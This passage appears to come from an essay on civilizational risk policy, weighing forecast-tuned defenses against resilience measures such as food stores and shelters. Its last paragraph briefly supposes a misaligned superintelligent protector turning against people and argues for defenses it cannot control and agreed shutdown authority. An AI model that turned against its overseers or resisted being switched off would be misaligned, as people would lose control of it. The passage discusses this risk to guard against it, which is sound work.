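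For foreseeable hazards, this conclusion agrees with Wildavsky's choice rule. A superintelligence would probably make this group of hazards much larger, since it could find more hazards and more remedies. It should still avoid tuning every defense to its forecasts. Buterin criticizes a California AI bill for this kind of tuning. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but developers soon trained a strong one for a reported $6 million.

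Resilience is the better choice against unmodeled hazards with familiar effects if they make up enough of the leftover risk. Suppose a program of food stores, clean air and spare hospitals stopped half of these catastrophes and no others. The leftover risk is 1.09 parts, of which 1 part is unmodeled and 0.09 parts are modeled. The program would therefore do more good than removing all the remaining modeled risk if hazards with familiar effects accounted for more than 18 percent of the unmodeled part. That seems likely today, but it would be less certain after a superintelligence had searched thoroughly for hazards.

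A superintelligence could respond to some hazards that are too fast for people, such as a power grid collapsing in less than a minute. It could not make a vaccine or move grain across an ocean in that time. Against physical harm that arrives within hours, the useful defenses are those already running or in people's homes. Early warning would make response more useful by allowing more time for it, so detection is worth funding even when nobody knows what it will detect.

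Protection against ubiquitous hazards has to come mostly from prevention, including slowing the technologies most likely to cause them. The argument for surveillance is strongest for these hazards, but a wrong decision about it could also do the most lasting damage here. Sealed shelters might still protect some people, which weakens the premise that nothing else works. Building a few would be a reasonable hedge, especially if automation made them cheap.

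Hidden and scattered defenses may hold against hostile groups of people, and decentralized ones leave no single target. If the opponent would be far more capable than humanity, most of the effort has to go into preventing it from arising. If alignment fails and the protector itself is the opponent, people can rely only on defenses that it does not control. They would need to build these defenses, and agree on who can switch the system off, before putting it in charge.
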